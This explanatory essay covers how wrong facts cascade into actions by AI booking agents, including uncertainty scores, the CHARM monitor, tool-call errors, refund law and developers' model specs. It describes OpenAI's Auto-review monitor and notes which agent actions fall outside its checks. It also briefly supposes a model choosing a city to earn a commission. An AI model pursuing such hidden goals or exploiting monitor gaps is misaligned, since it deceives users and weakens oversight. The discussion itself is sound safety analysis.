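Researchers usually measure such scores by their *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SAUP's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 with three models on three sets of questions. For the smallest model on one set, SAUP raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.79. For GPT-4o on another set, a plain average of the steps did slightly better than the trained weights.

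*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty of a step into a part inherited from earlier steps and a part that remains once those steps are fixed. Suppose an agent, run many times, picks Vancouver half the time and New Orleans half the time, and always picks the same hotel in each city. The choice of hotel is as uncertain as a coin toss, but all of that uncertainty is inherited from the choice of city, because once the city is fixed, the hotel is certain.

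UProp estimates the inherited part by running the task ten times by default and sampling ten alternatives at each step. Its average AUROC was 0.77 on tasks in a Linux operating system and 0.63 on a set of general questions, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 for the best older method. By design, an earlier step that comes out the same way every time adds no uncertainty, so an agent that picks Vancouver in all ten runs looks perfectly reliable.

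A newer method, RUPA, comes closest to booking because *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on τ²-bench, among other tasks. RUPA links each step to the earlier steps it seems to depend on and passes uncertainty along those links. With six open models, its AUROC on τ²-bench ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. It beat SAUP for all six, but UProp did better for two. τ²-bench has no labels for single turns, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, so such tests compare a score only with the final outcome and don't show whether it points to the right step.

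In a preliminary test on the airline tasks, the researchers tried two simple scores with one model. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485, no better than chance. The probability of its text had an AUROC of 0.205, which they describe as close to random guessing. But a score that low is informative, because reversing it would give 0.795. Either the model gave its text higher probability in the runs that failed, or someone reversed the sign by mistake. The sample may also have been small, because a random score got 0.441 rather than about 0.5.

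RUPA relies partly on signs of trouble such as failed tool calls, empty results and repetition. In the failed runs the researchers analysed, the most suspicious step was nearly always one that repeated earlier work. These signs help find an agent that is stuck, but an agent that smoothly books a flight, a hotel and a taxi in Vancouver would produce none of them.

Confidence scores can also be poor predictors of failure until a run ends. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long web searches. Confidence stated at the end of a run predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the scores they tested averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

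Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents abandoning one line of search for another. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and on the fifth step it opened the page about the right man. A safeguard that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped it just before it succeeded. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low.

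A booking agent can follow this advice only if it plans the whole trip before it pays for anything. Even then, the result may not apply to it, because a search agent keeps testing its answer until the end, while a booking agent may choose the city at the start and never recheck it.

A system that scores trips for risk also needs a rule for acting on the scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trips have the wrong city, and a score has an AUROC of 0.7. If the scores of good and bad trips follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 25 of the bad trips will also flag about 218 good ones. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag only triggers another check of the organiser's page, but not if it interrupts the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even an accurate estimate of risk doesn't determine the right intervention. It also found cases in which changing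 the task or the test procedure reversed the result of a comparison between methods.

### A monitor between the steps

CHARM, the system in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), combines an uncertainty score with two other checks. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model retrieves documents and bases its answer on them. CHARM examines what one stage of the work passes to the next. One program checks whether the text follows from the evidence, another measures whether its meaning has drifted, and a third looks for confidence that rises faster than expected. The alarm goes off when

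0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55

where each term is a score for how suspicious the text looks. Depending on the stage and the scores, CHARM then retrieves new documents, calls in a second model, or goes back to the last clean stage and repeats the work from there.

The paper reports that CHARM detected 89.4% of 1,500 planted errors, on average just after the second of five stages. It repaired 91.3% of the errors it detected, or about 82% of all those planted, which roughly matches the 82.1% reduction in wrong final answers. When the agent only reviewed its own final answer, it caught 12.8% of the errors.

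The researchers planted errors by using GPT-4o to write false versions of documents, putting misleading hints into the agent's working text, adding false passages to the document collection, and deleting words of doubt such as "possibly". They also ran CHARM on 50 failures in which they had planted nothing.

| Origin of the error | Runs | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| False version of the top search result | 500 | 92.5% |
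| Misleading hint | 400 | 86.1% |
| False passages in the document collection | 400 | 87.8% |
| Mixture of all four methods | 200 | 91.2% |
| The agent itself | 50 | 76% |

The gap between planted and natural errors is larger than it looks. For planted errors, the table counts only alarms that came no later than one stage after the error. For natural errors, any alarm before the final stage seems to count. By that rule, CHARM detected all 1,500 planted errors but only 38 of the 50 natural ones. In the other 12, the error appeared only in the final stage, which CHARM does not monitor.

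For the mixed set, the researchers also checked that each planted error had produced a "detectable cascade", so the set is unlikely to include the errors that are hardest to detect. They acknowledge that their planted errors are easier to tell from the truth than some natural ones. When they added three similar but false documents to each run in this set, the detection rate fell from 91.2% to 84.1%.

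CHARM also raised a false alarm in 5.3% of clean runs. The paper gives the number of clean runs as 500, although the four groups it lists add up to 600. If the rates held for bookings, and 50 of 1,000 trips had a wrong city, CHARM would flag about 45 of those trips and about 50 correct ones. That would be much better than the uncertainty score in the earlier example.

But the rates probably wouldn't hold for the Vancouver case. If the agent reads a genuine page about an earlier conference, its statement follows from the evidence, stays on the subject and may not involve a jump in confidence. Even a statement that clearly contradicts the evidence may get through. If each score runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's thresholds suggest, the evidence check can contribute at most 0.4, so it can't trigger the alarm on its own.

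The most reliable repair used a second model, which fixed 95.2% of the errors it handled. This model saw only the question and the doubtful claim, and it consulted a separate copy of Wikipedia, so it was unlikely to repeat the first model's mistake for the same reason. However, that copy was a fixed snapshot from the time of the experiment. An old snapshot is fine for history questions but would be a poor source for details of next year's conference.

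OpenAI uses another kind of monitor, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. A separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action that crosses a boundary, such as leaving the restricted part of the computer it works in, and the software stops the run after repeated refusals. OpenAI says Auto-review approved about 99% of these actions in its own staff's use of Codex in March 2026. It tested safety on partly artificial cases, because everyday use contains too few dangerous actions. The 99% figure therefore shows that Auto-review rarely blocks Codex, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions Auto-review catches.

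OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* warns that the automatic reviewer can make mistakes and that it examines an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If a booking agent had this kind of reviewer, the reviewer would not check the agent's mistaken statement that the conference is in Vancouver, or the hotel search, because neither crosses a boundary. It would check the payment, but to catch the mistake it would have to look up the conference, as a user at an approval screen would.

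### Correcting the tool call

Other remedies try to make the model choose the right tool and fill in its arguments correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on two small open models. Three retrain the model, and two adjust its internal activity while it runs.

The researchers tuned all five on a standard set of tools. They then changed the name, description or argument names of the correct tool, or added tools that looked similar but did something else. They might rename "search_flights" to "find_itineraries", for example. The agent always had a tool that could do the task.

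The table gives the error rates for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for EscapeGuard, the researchers' method. In most rows, only a wrong choice of tool counts as an error, but in the two rows with new argument names, wrong arguments count too.

| Change to the tools | No remedy | Average of the five remedies | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Equivalent tool with another name | 50.4% | 55.2% | 8.6% |
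| New description | 31.5% | 33.8% | 8.1% |
| New argument names | 46.1% | 45.1% | 29.5% |
| New name, description and argument names | 59.6% | 63.9% | 25.4% |
| Similar but wrong tools added | 38.0% | 41.0% | 24.3% |

Across both models, the five remedies reduced errors by 8.0 percentage points on average with the standard tools. The paper also reports that they increased errors by 13.5 points across the other five settings, but this is the sum of the five changes, so the average increase was about 2.7 points per setting. Over all six settings, the error rate was about one point higher with the remedies than without them, so they did little harm overall, but their benefit disappeared. Qi and colleagues call this *hallucination escape*.

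They trace it to habits that the models learned in training. When they hid the list of tools and asked for a tool call anyway, models typically gave the same tool name in 61–78% of attempts at a given request. Such a habit is harmless when the real tool has the expected name, but when it doesn't, a model with a strong habit is more likely to call the tool it expected. The remedies strengthened these habits, and those that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most. This is a correlation across only ten combinations of remedy and model, but it fits a further test, in which removing the part of one remedy that reinforced the habit stopped the escape and kept most of the benefit.

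EscapeGuard first uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's habit conflicts with the available tools. If the conflict is strong enough, it increases the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions, and then to the arguments of the tool the model has chosen. Averaged over the six settings, errors fell from 41.4% to 17.2% for Llama and from 38.7% to 15.6% for the other model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

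In tests with six models, EscapeGuard reduced invented argument names by between 1.3 and 6.9 points, but wrong values by less than one point. A tool's definition specifies that the argument is called "destination" and takes an airport code, but not whether the code should be YVR or MSY. For trips, wrong values are the more serious error, because a booking system rejects unknown argument names but accepts the code of any real airport.

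More capable models also struggled with renamed tools. Four recent ones chose a wrong tool in 3.9–8.6% of cases with the standard definitions and in 19.6–31.4% after the tools were renamed. A travel company that tests its agent with one airline's software should therefore repeat the test with every other airline it connects to.

### Delaying or reversing the payment

Some wrong facts will get past all these checks, so it also matters how easily the agent can undo its actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes an earlier agent that used a web browser, rates actions by their potential harm and how easy they are to reverse. Buying the wrong shoes is one of its examples of a purchase that needs safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), purchases through the wallet keep the payment card's usual protections for eligible disputes, but a dispute is a slow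 way to correct a hotel booking.

It is better to keep the booking reversible from the start. Some airlines hold a seat for a limited time before the customer has to pay, and many hotels offer a rate with free cancellation until a certain date. Suppose 5% of trips are booked to the wrong city, each mistake costs $1,500, and the traveller discovers 60% of the mistakes before the deadline. Flexible bookings then reduce the average loss from $75 to $30 per trip, so they are worth paying up to $45 more for. The 60% is the uncertain figure, and if nobody checks the city again before the deadline, the flexible rate prevents no losses. An agent could look up the conference again a few days before each deadline, when the organiser's page may also be easier to find.

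Undoing a booking is harder than undoing work on a computer, where Shen and colleagues could restore an agent's files exactly. CHARM can return to an earlier stage and repeat the reasoning, which fixed 91.7% of the errors it handled this way, but its agent only answered questions. An agent can't restore a hotel's records to an earlier state, so it has to ask the hotel to cancel the reservation, and the hotel may refuse or charge a fee. By then, the room or flight the traveller needs may have become more expensive.

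Cancelling one booking does not correct the others either. If the agent cancels only the Vancouver hotel, the traveller still has a flight to Vancouver, and the agent may book another hotel there to match the flight. The travel system that Daneshi and colleagues built could do this, because it plans around confirmed bookings.

The agent should therefore start from the source error and work forwards:

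1. Stop making new bookings, look up the city on the organiser's page for 2023, and correct it in the trip's record. Keep a note that earlier bookings relied on Vancouver, since such notes helped the models in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.
2. List everything that used the wrong city, including values calculated from it, such as a budget in Canadian dollars. This is quick if the agent recorded what each conclusion depended on, as Wang and colleagues propose. Otherwise it has to go through every booking and ask whether it would have been different in New Orleans.
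3. Find replacements and sort the items by deadline. Then cancel or change each one, with the user's approval for any fee.
4. Check each company's booking system to confirm that the change went through, and tell the user what was wrong, what has changed, what it cost and what remains to be done.

Suppose the agent discovers the mistake on 20 November 2023. The trip might then look like this, with invented deadlines.

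| Item | Used the wrong city? | Deadline | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry documents for Canada | Yes | None, but new ones take time | Apply for US documents at once |
| Flight to Vancouver, on hold | Yes | 21 November | Find a flight to New Orleans, then release the hold |
| Hotel in Vancouver | Yes | 3 December | Reserve a room in New Orleans, then cancel |
| Transfer in Vancouver | Yes | 9 December | Cancel, and book a new one once the flight is settled |
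| Conference registration | No | – | Keep |
| Days off work | No | – | Keep, unless the new flight times require a change |

The entry documents come first because they may take longest to replace, even though there is nothing to cancel. Finding a replacement before cancelling also matters when the old booking still has some value, as Sophia Taylor's ticket did in the simulated airline conversation. The order matters less for a hotel in the wrong city, but the agent still has to cancel that booking before the deadline, even if it finds no room in New Orleans.

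This procedure combines results from separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole on real bookings. Its weakest point is probably the list in step 2, because any item the agent leaves out stays wrong while the trip appears to be repaired. The list should also include messages the agent has sent. If it emailed a colleague to arrange dinner in Vancouver, it can't take the email back, so it needs to send a correction.

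## Why this is a safety question, and who bears the loss

A colleague can ignore a dinner invitation for Vancouver once the correction arrives, but somebody has to pay for the non-refundable flight. In 2023 Ma and colleagues called errors like this a safety problem without explaining why. Four claims support their view. An assistant that acts can do harm beyond misleading people. Some actions can't be undone. Giving the assistant more autonomy removes the point where a person would notice the mistake. And a widely used model can repeat the same wrong fact for many people at once.

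### How well the four claims hold up

Text alone can do a lot of harm. Air Canada's chatbot only answered a question, and Moffatt still lost several hundred dollars. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lists "execution errors" as one of three broad kinds of risk (OpenAI, 2025). In these errors, the model understands the task but gets something wrong. OpenAI's examples, a wrong dose of medicine and damaging false information about a person, are both errors in text.

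An agent, though, can act on an error and cause harm without anyone believing it. Moffatt had to trust the chatbot's answer before it could lead to a loss, and could have stopped before buying either ticket.

Some consequences are harder to reverse than others. American Airlines could have refunded the passenger from Traverse City but could not have given back the nearly seven hours the new route added. OpenAI counts ticket purchases, sent emails and deleted files among a model's side effects. It prefers actions the model can easily reverse itself to those the user has to reverse. By that standard, a hotel booking the assistant can cancel online is safer than one at the same price that the guest must cancel by phone.

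The Traverse City case also supports the claim about autonomy, since the passenger would surely have refused the new route if anyone had asked. But people often approve mistakes, so removing their confirmation takes away less protection than it would if they caught every error. Suppose again that 5% of trips have the wrong city, and that users asked to confirm the city would notice 40% of these errors. Removing the confirmation would then raise the share of trips that go wrong from 3% to 5%. That is a real loss of protection, but most of the errors were getting through even with the confirmation.

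The claim about scale is the strongest, because it hardly applies to human travel agents. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic makes a related point in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it writes that all copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake adds up. The tests by Qi and colleagues, in which models kept giving the same name for a tool they could not see, fit this description.

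Suppose 1,000 people ask one assistant to book the same conference, and each booking has a 5% chance of being for the wrong city. If the errors are independent, about 50 people will go to the wrong city, and almost never more than 75. If the assistant relies on the same web page for everyone, there is a 95% chance that nobody goes to the wrong city and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 in both cases, but when everyone has the same error, a traveller can't find it by comparing plans with a colleague who used the same assistant.

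However, scale makes errors easier to repair. After the first complaint, the company can correct the fact for everybody and warn those who have already booked, which nobody could do across a thousand separate travel agents.

### A product fault?

A critic could accept all this and still argue that booking the wrong hotel is a product fault, which can be dealt with without a theory of AI safety. Human travel agents have always made such mistakes. The customer complains, may get some money back, and goes elsewhere next time.

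Using the word "safety" so broadly can also make a company's safety record misleading. In Anthropic's constitution, being safe mainly means not undermining human oversight of AI. An assistant that books a hotel in Vancouver by mistake doesn't undermine oversight, and would presumably cancel the booking if its user told it to. If a company counted such bookings as safety incidents, it could report great progress on safety by improving its conference lookups, even if its models became no easier to control.

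In its list of risks, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec separated execution errors from misaligned goals, where a model pursues the wrong objective. The version of 29 October 2026 puts all failures that originate with the model in one category. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would prefer to keep the distinction, which is useful for bookings too. A model that chose Vancouver to earn a commission would make the same reservation as one that had the wrong city, but looking up the city would help only the mistaken model.

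The critic's argument about markets and refunds is weaker. A hotel in Vancouver that provides the room it promised has no particular reason to refund the guest. Travellers also can't easily switch to the most accurate assistant, because companies don't publish how many trips go wrong.

The same mechanism operates outside travel. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, published an account of losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Gupta had asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. The agent moved the files one by one to the same nonexistent folder, so each file replaced the one before it and only the last was left.

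The original error was the agent's false belief that the folder existed, and every later command relied on it. None of those commands failed visibly, but checking the disk before moving any files would have prevented the loss. The files were only coding experiments, but the agent could have made the same mistake with a company's records.

Factual errors that carry into bookings and other actions are therefore a safety problem in the ordinary engineering sense of preventing accidents. This doesn't make them evidence that a model has bad goals, and a company should report them separately from any such evidence.

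### Ranking actions by the harm they can do

An assistant can ask its user only so many questions, so it has to know which actions need the most care. That depends on how much the user could lose, how long the user has to undo the action, and when the mistake is likely to be discovered. It helps to compare the last two, because a booking is irreversible in practice if the user normally discovers the mistake after the cancellation deadline.

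The table ranks four mistakes from least to most serious. The hotel is the one from the earlier examples, at $180 a night.

| Mistake | Possible loss | How long it can be undone | When it probably comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable hotel in the wrong city | Nothing before the deadline, up to $1,080 after it | Until shortly before arrival | When the traveller next checks the conference details |
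| Non-refundable fare to the wrong city | The whole fare | Sometimes for 24 hours | When the traveller next checks the conference details, perhaps weeks later |
| Cancelling a flight the traveller needs | The value of the ticket and the higher price of a new seat | Often not at all | Within minutes, if the airline sends an email |
| Wrong answer about a visa | The whole trip | While there is still time to apply | At the airport |

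The cancelled flight is more serious than the fare, even though the traveller hears about it sooner, because they may not be able to get the seat back. Finding out early still helps a little, since the traveller can look for another seat before the price rises.

The most serious mistake in the table is the wrong visa answer, which the assistant only states in chat. An assistant that asks for approval only before payments would give that answer without any extra check, and it would look no more important than a restaurant tip. The assistant should therefore look up visa rules on the government's own website even when it is only chatting.

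The order depends on the amount at stake and can change over time. A $40 fare matters less than a week's hotel stay, and a refundable hotel booking becomes non-refundable when its cancellation deadline passes. For any booking, the assistant can compare that deadline with the next day somebody will check the facts behind the booking. If the check falls after the deadline, the assistant should bring it forward.

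### Who pays for a wrong booking

Unless a rule or contract shifts the loss, the traveller usually pays for an assistant's mistake, because the airline or hotel sold exactly what the assistant ordered. Moffatt could claim against Air Canada because the chatbot belonged to the airline. The airline has a good defence when the mistake was made by the traveller's own assistant.

A US Department of Transportation regulation requires airlines either to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty, if the booking is made at least a week before departure. The regulation applies to airlines, so a traveller whose agent buys the ticket from an online travel agency may not have this right.

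For foreign airlines, the regulation covers only flights to and from the United States. A traveller can therefore use the 24-hour rule if an agent books a British airline's flight from London to New Orleans, but not if it wrongly books the same airline's flight from London to Vancouver. In that case, the error also removes one way of correcting it. Even where the rule applies, software has time to check the city again within 24 hours, but a traveller who next looks at the conference website a week later will probably find the mistake too late.

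In the European Union, the right to withdraw from an online purchase does not usually cover travel. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. It makes an exception for hotel stays, car rentals and leisure services on specific dates, because a hotel, for example, sets a room aside and may not be able to fill it again. Most of the directive's rules, including the right to withdraw, do not apply to passenger transport at all.

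The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 deals with booking mistakes more directly. A trader who agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during the booking process, except those attributable to the traveller. An assistant that sells a flight and hotel together at one price seems more likely to fall under this rule than one that fills in forms on other companies' websites. The trader would have trouble blaming a traveller who wrote "NeurIPS 2023" if the assistant looked up 2022, but could much more easily blame one who gave the wrong week.

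US contract law had rules for software that makes contracts long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, calls such software an *electronic agent* and lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

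The 1999 act also protects people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. They can undo the result if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. This rule fits a customer who types 11 tickets instead of 1 on a website with no review page.

The rule fits the trip to Vancouver much less well. It covers an error by an individual, but here the traveller's software entered the city. The protection is also lost if the traveller had a chance to correct the error, and most booking sites give that chance by showing the details before payment. An approval screen can therefore prevent a mistake, but if the traveller overlooks the mistake, the screen can make it harder to undo legally.

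The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can adopt in whole or in part. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

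The exception helps only with errors that look strange to the seller. If one traveller books 60 rooms, the hotel might well have to ask whether this is right. The exception doesn't help a traveller who books one room in Vancouver for six nights when the conference is in New Orleans, because the hotel can't know where the conference is and so has no reason to ask.

The traveller could still try to recover the money from the company behind the assistant. Under the US terms of use that OpenAI put into effect in December 2024, users were supposed to check the accuracy of its output before relying on it. The terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. If the mistake about the city cost $1,500, the traveller would bear at least $1,260 of the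 loss, and could recover the other $240 only by showing that OpenAI was liable for it. Consumer law in some countries restricts such limits, so the result may be different there.

When an assistant makes an ordinary error, such as giving the wrong city, the person who knows least about how it works is likely to bear most of the loss. The assistant's maker could reduce these errors more cheaply than any of its customers could, but its terms give it little financial reason to do so. Guaranteeing compensation for bookings based on a wrong fact would give it a reason. It would also help the company count these errors, because travellers would report them to get their money.

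### United's ban on booking agents

United Airlines has chosen to bar other companies' AI agents. On 11 November 2026 it changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept with a ticket, to prohibit using AI agents to make, change or service tickets or buy anything else from the airline. The definition, quoted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026), covers software that acts even partly by itself, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Approving a booking by fingerprint in ChatGPT Wallet would therefore not make it acceptable. The definition also covers searching for flights, and Schlappig notes that it could affect tools that look for seats passengers can buy with miles.

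United Airlines' announcement, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), gives three reasons for the restrictions. Customers who share their login details with an assistant may expose sensitive information. The assistant may buy something, change an account or use miles without the customer intending it. It may also break federal rules, for instance at check-in, where a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. United is also restricting agents that reach it through travel agencies and comparison sites.

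The reasons do not include false facts, although an "unintended purchase" could include a ticket to the wrong city. The rule about bags comes closest to the problem of errors carrying into actions. An agent can tick the box, but it has not seen the suitcase and, unlike the traveller, would only be assuming who packed it.

United may also have commercial reasons. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, who thinks the airline doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, or the cost of all the flight searches that agents would make. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines were partly concerned that AI intermediaries could one day ask to be paid, according to *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026). United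 could have these motives and also be genuinely concerned about passwords. Bank of America had warned its customers a week earlier never to share their login details with agents, according to *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026).

Smalley also quotes Raj Ananthanpillai, the head of the identity verification company Trua, who thinks blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and recommends verified identity tokens instead. Trua has an obvious interest in that solution. The tokens would address the complaint about shared passwords, but they wouldn't prevent an error such as a wrong conference city.

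The ban on agents has a mixed effect on error cascades. An assistant can still tell someone that NeurIPS is in Vancouver, and that person can then book the flight on United's website. Entering the city and dates themselves gives them another chance to notice the mistake, but they are unlikely to notice it if they believe the assistant, as Moffatt believed the chatbot. The ban also prevents agents from fixing mistakes, such as by cancelling a wrong ticket within 24 hours while the traveller is asleep.

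In its announcement, United promised a help page that would include advice for customers whose agent "takes an unintended action", but did not offer to refund them.

### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, the model repeats the dates, departure airport and hotel area, proposes a budget of $4,000 and asks for corrections before it books anything.

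For a conference trip, such a list would show the user "Vancouver" at the right moment, before any money is spent, but it would not show where the city came from. OpenAI suggests storing the agreed scope as a record with fields for permitted tools, limits on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and additional details. The conference city and its source would have to go under additional details, though they are at least as important as the budget.

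OpenAI recommends that, before an irreversible step, a model take measures such as backing up data, doing a trial run, and recording what it did and how to reverse it. When booking a hotel, an agent can go as far as the payment page, read the cancellation terms and save the deadline with the reservation. OpenAI also wants the model to lean towards asking before a costly action if the user may have mistyped or misremembered something. This applies to the traveller who thinks the conference is at the end of November, like last year, provided the model has some reason to doubt the date.

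The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memories, earlier conversations and results from tools. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should weigh the usefulness of such context against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If an action is expensive or something is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the recipient's bank details have changed. A booking agent could likewise check with the user when a conference has moved since their last trip.

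OpenAI weakened another rule in the same update. The duty to control and communicate side effects used to be at the root level, which neither users nor developers can override. It is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also cites a response from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Users who are tired of questions, like the founder who told his Dot to manage the office move by itself, are probably the most likely to set the duty aside.

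Anthropic's constitution contains fewer procedures and more explanation. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works autonomously. It says a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Waiting can take a lot of time in long tasks, so Anthropic also suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question, or make its choices clear and reversible, while it continues to work. On the conference trip, Claude could put the flight on hold, ask about the city and compare hotels in the meantime.

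Both companies therefore want a pause before a step that is hard to undo. OpenAI relies more on an agreement at the start, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement during the task. The early agreement is better when the error is a wrong conference city, because everything else depends on the city. Only a later pause would help if a fare's terms turn out to be stricter than expected.

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect a model that discovers its own mistake to be open about it. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, including its mistakes, and to take responsibility for them without excessive self-criticism. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec requires the model to make errors and risks visible. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave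 as the document describes.

After such an admission, the assistant still has to repair the trip. If it had followed OpenAI's advice to record each action and how to reverse it, starting with its first action, that record would list most of the bookings it needs to change.
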